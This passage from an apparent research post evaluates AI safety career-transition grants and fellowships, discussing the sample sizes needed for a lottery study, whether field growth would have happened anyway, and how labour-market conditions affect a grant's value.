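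A lottery among several hundred transition applicants would be much more informative. In the invented example, the grants raised the share of people with safety careers from 45% to 60%, and a lottery would need about 170 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. BlueDot's 84 transition grants so far are too few, and most presumably didn't go to borderline applicants, so it might take BlueDot several years to reach that number. A lottery for its far more numerous rapid grants would get there sooner, but such small grants may also have less effect.

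Evaluators could learn more from the same number of people by counting months of safety work instead of only whether someone entered the field, because the count would also reflect starting sooner or staying longer. A study of past applicants that has to adjust for differences in their scores would usually need more people than the table suggests.

### Would the field have grown anyway?

AI safety has grown a lot since 2018, and most of that growth cannot be due to these two programmes. Rose believed that the 217 respondents in 2020 were a substantial fraction of all the promising people who had recently started working on long-term risks, so there were probably only hundreds of such people. More than 2,000 people may finish AI safety fellowships in 2026 alone. This is a large increase, even though the two groups are not directly comparable, because the first includes people working on other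 risks but only those the funder considered promising.

The study of nine fellowships in safety and governance implies that at least 480 people now work in the field. The true figure must be much higher, because the study left out many alumni and everyone who entered by another route. The thirteen fellows who work mainly on catastrophic risk are less than 3% of the 480.

People may instead have entered the field because of progress in AI itself. As systems became more capable, more students heard about the risks, and companies and governments started to hire people to work on them. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* notes that before 2023 many more people came to the field through effective altruism, while now they more often encounter AI safety directly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists other ways in, including fellowships from MATS, GovAI, Tarbell and the Future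 Impact Group, as well as careers advice. Someone who doesn't get a transition grant today has more alternatives than they would have had in 2020.

This explanation also fits the difference between the early and late classes of fellows, since the later classes had more safety jobs to choose from. The money was about the same every year, so it cannot explain why the results changed.

Many of the 2018 and 2019 fellows were looking for work just as safety teams were expanding, yet none is known to work mainly on catastrophic risk. Neither the fellowship nor the better job market was enough to make them change subject entirely. What applicants already cared about seems to have mattered more than either.

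More hiring can also make a grant more useful. Helping one more person qualify can add someone to the field when organisations cannot find enough good people, but may only change who gets the job when jobs are scarce. One commenter on the capacity-building essay expects donations from Anthropic's staff and growing public concern to make money much easier to find, leaving a shortage of people and projects worth funding. Another funder could then more easily replace a transition grant, but each person who entered the field because of one would be more valuable.
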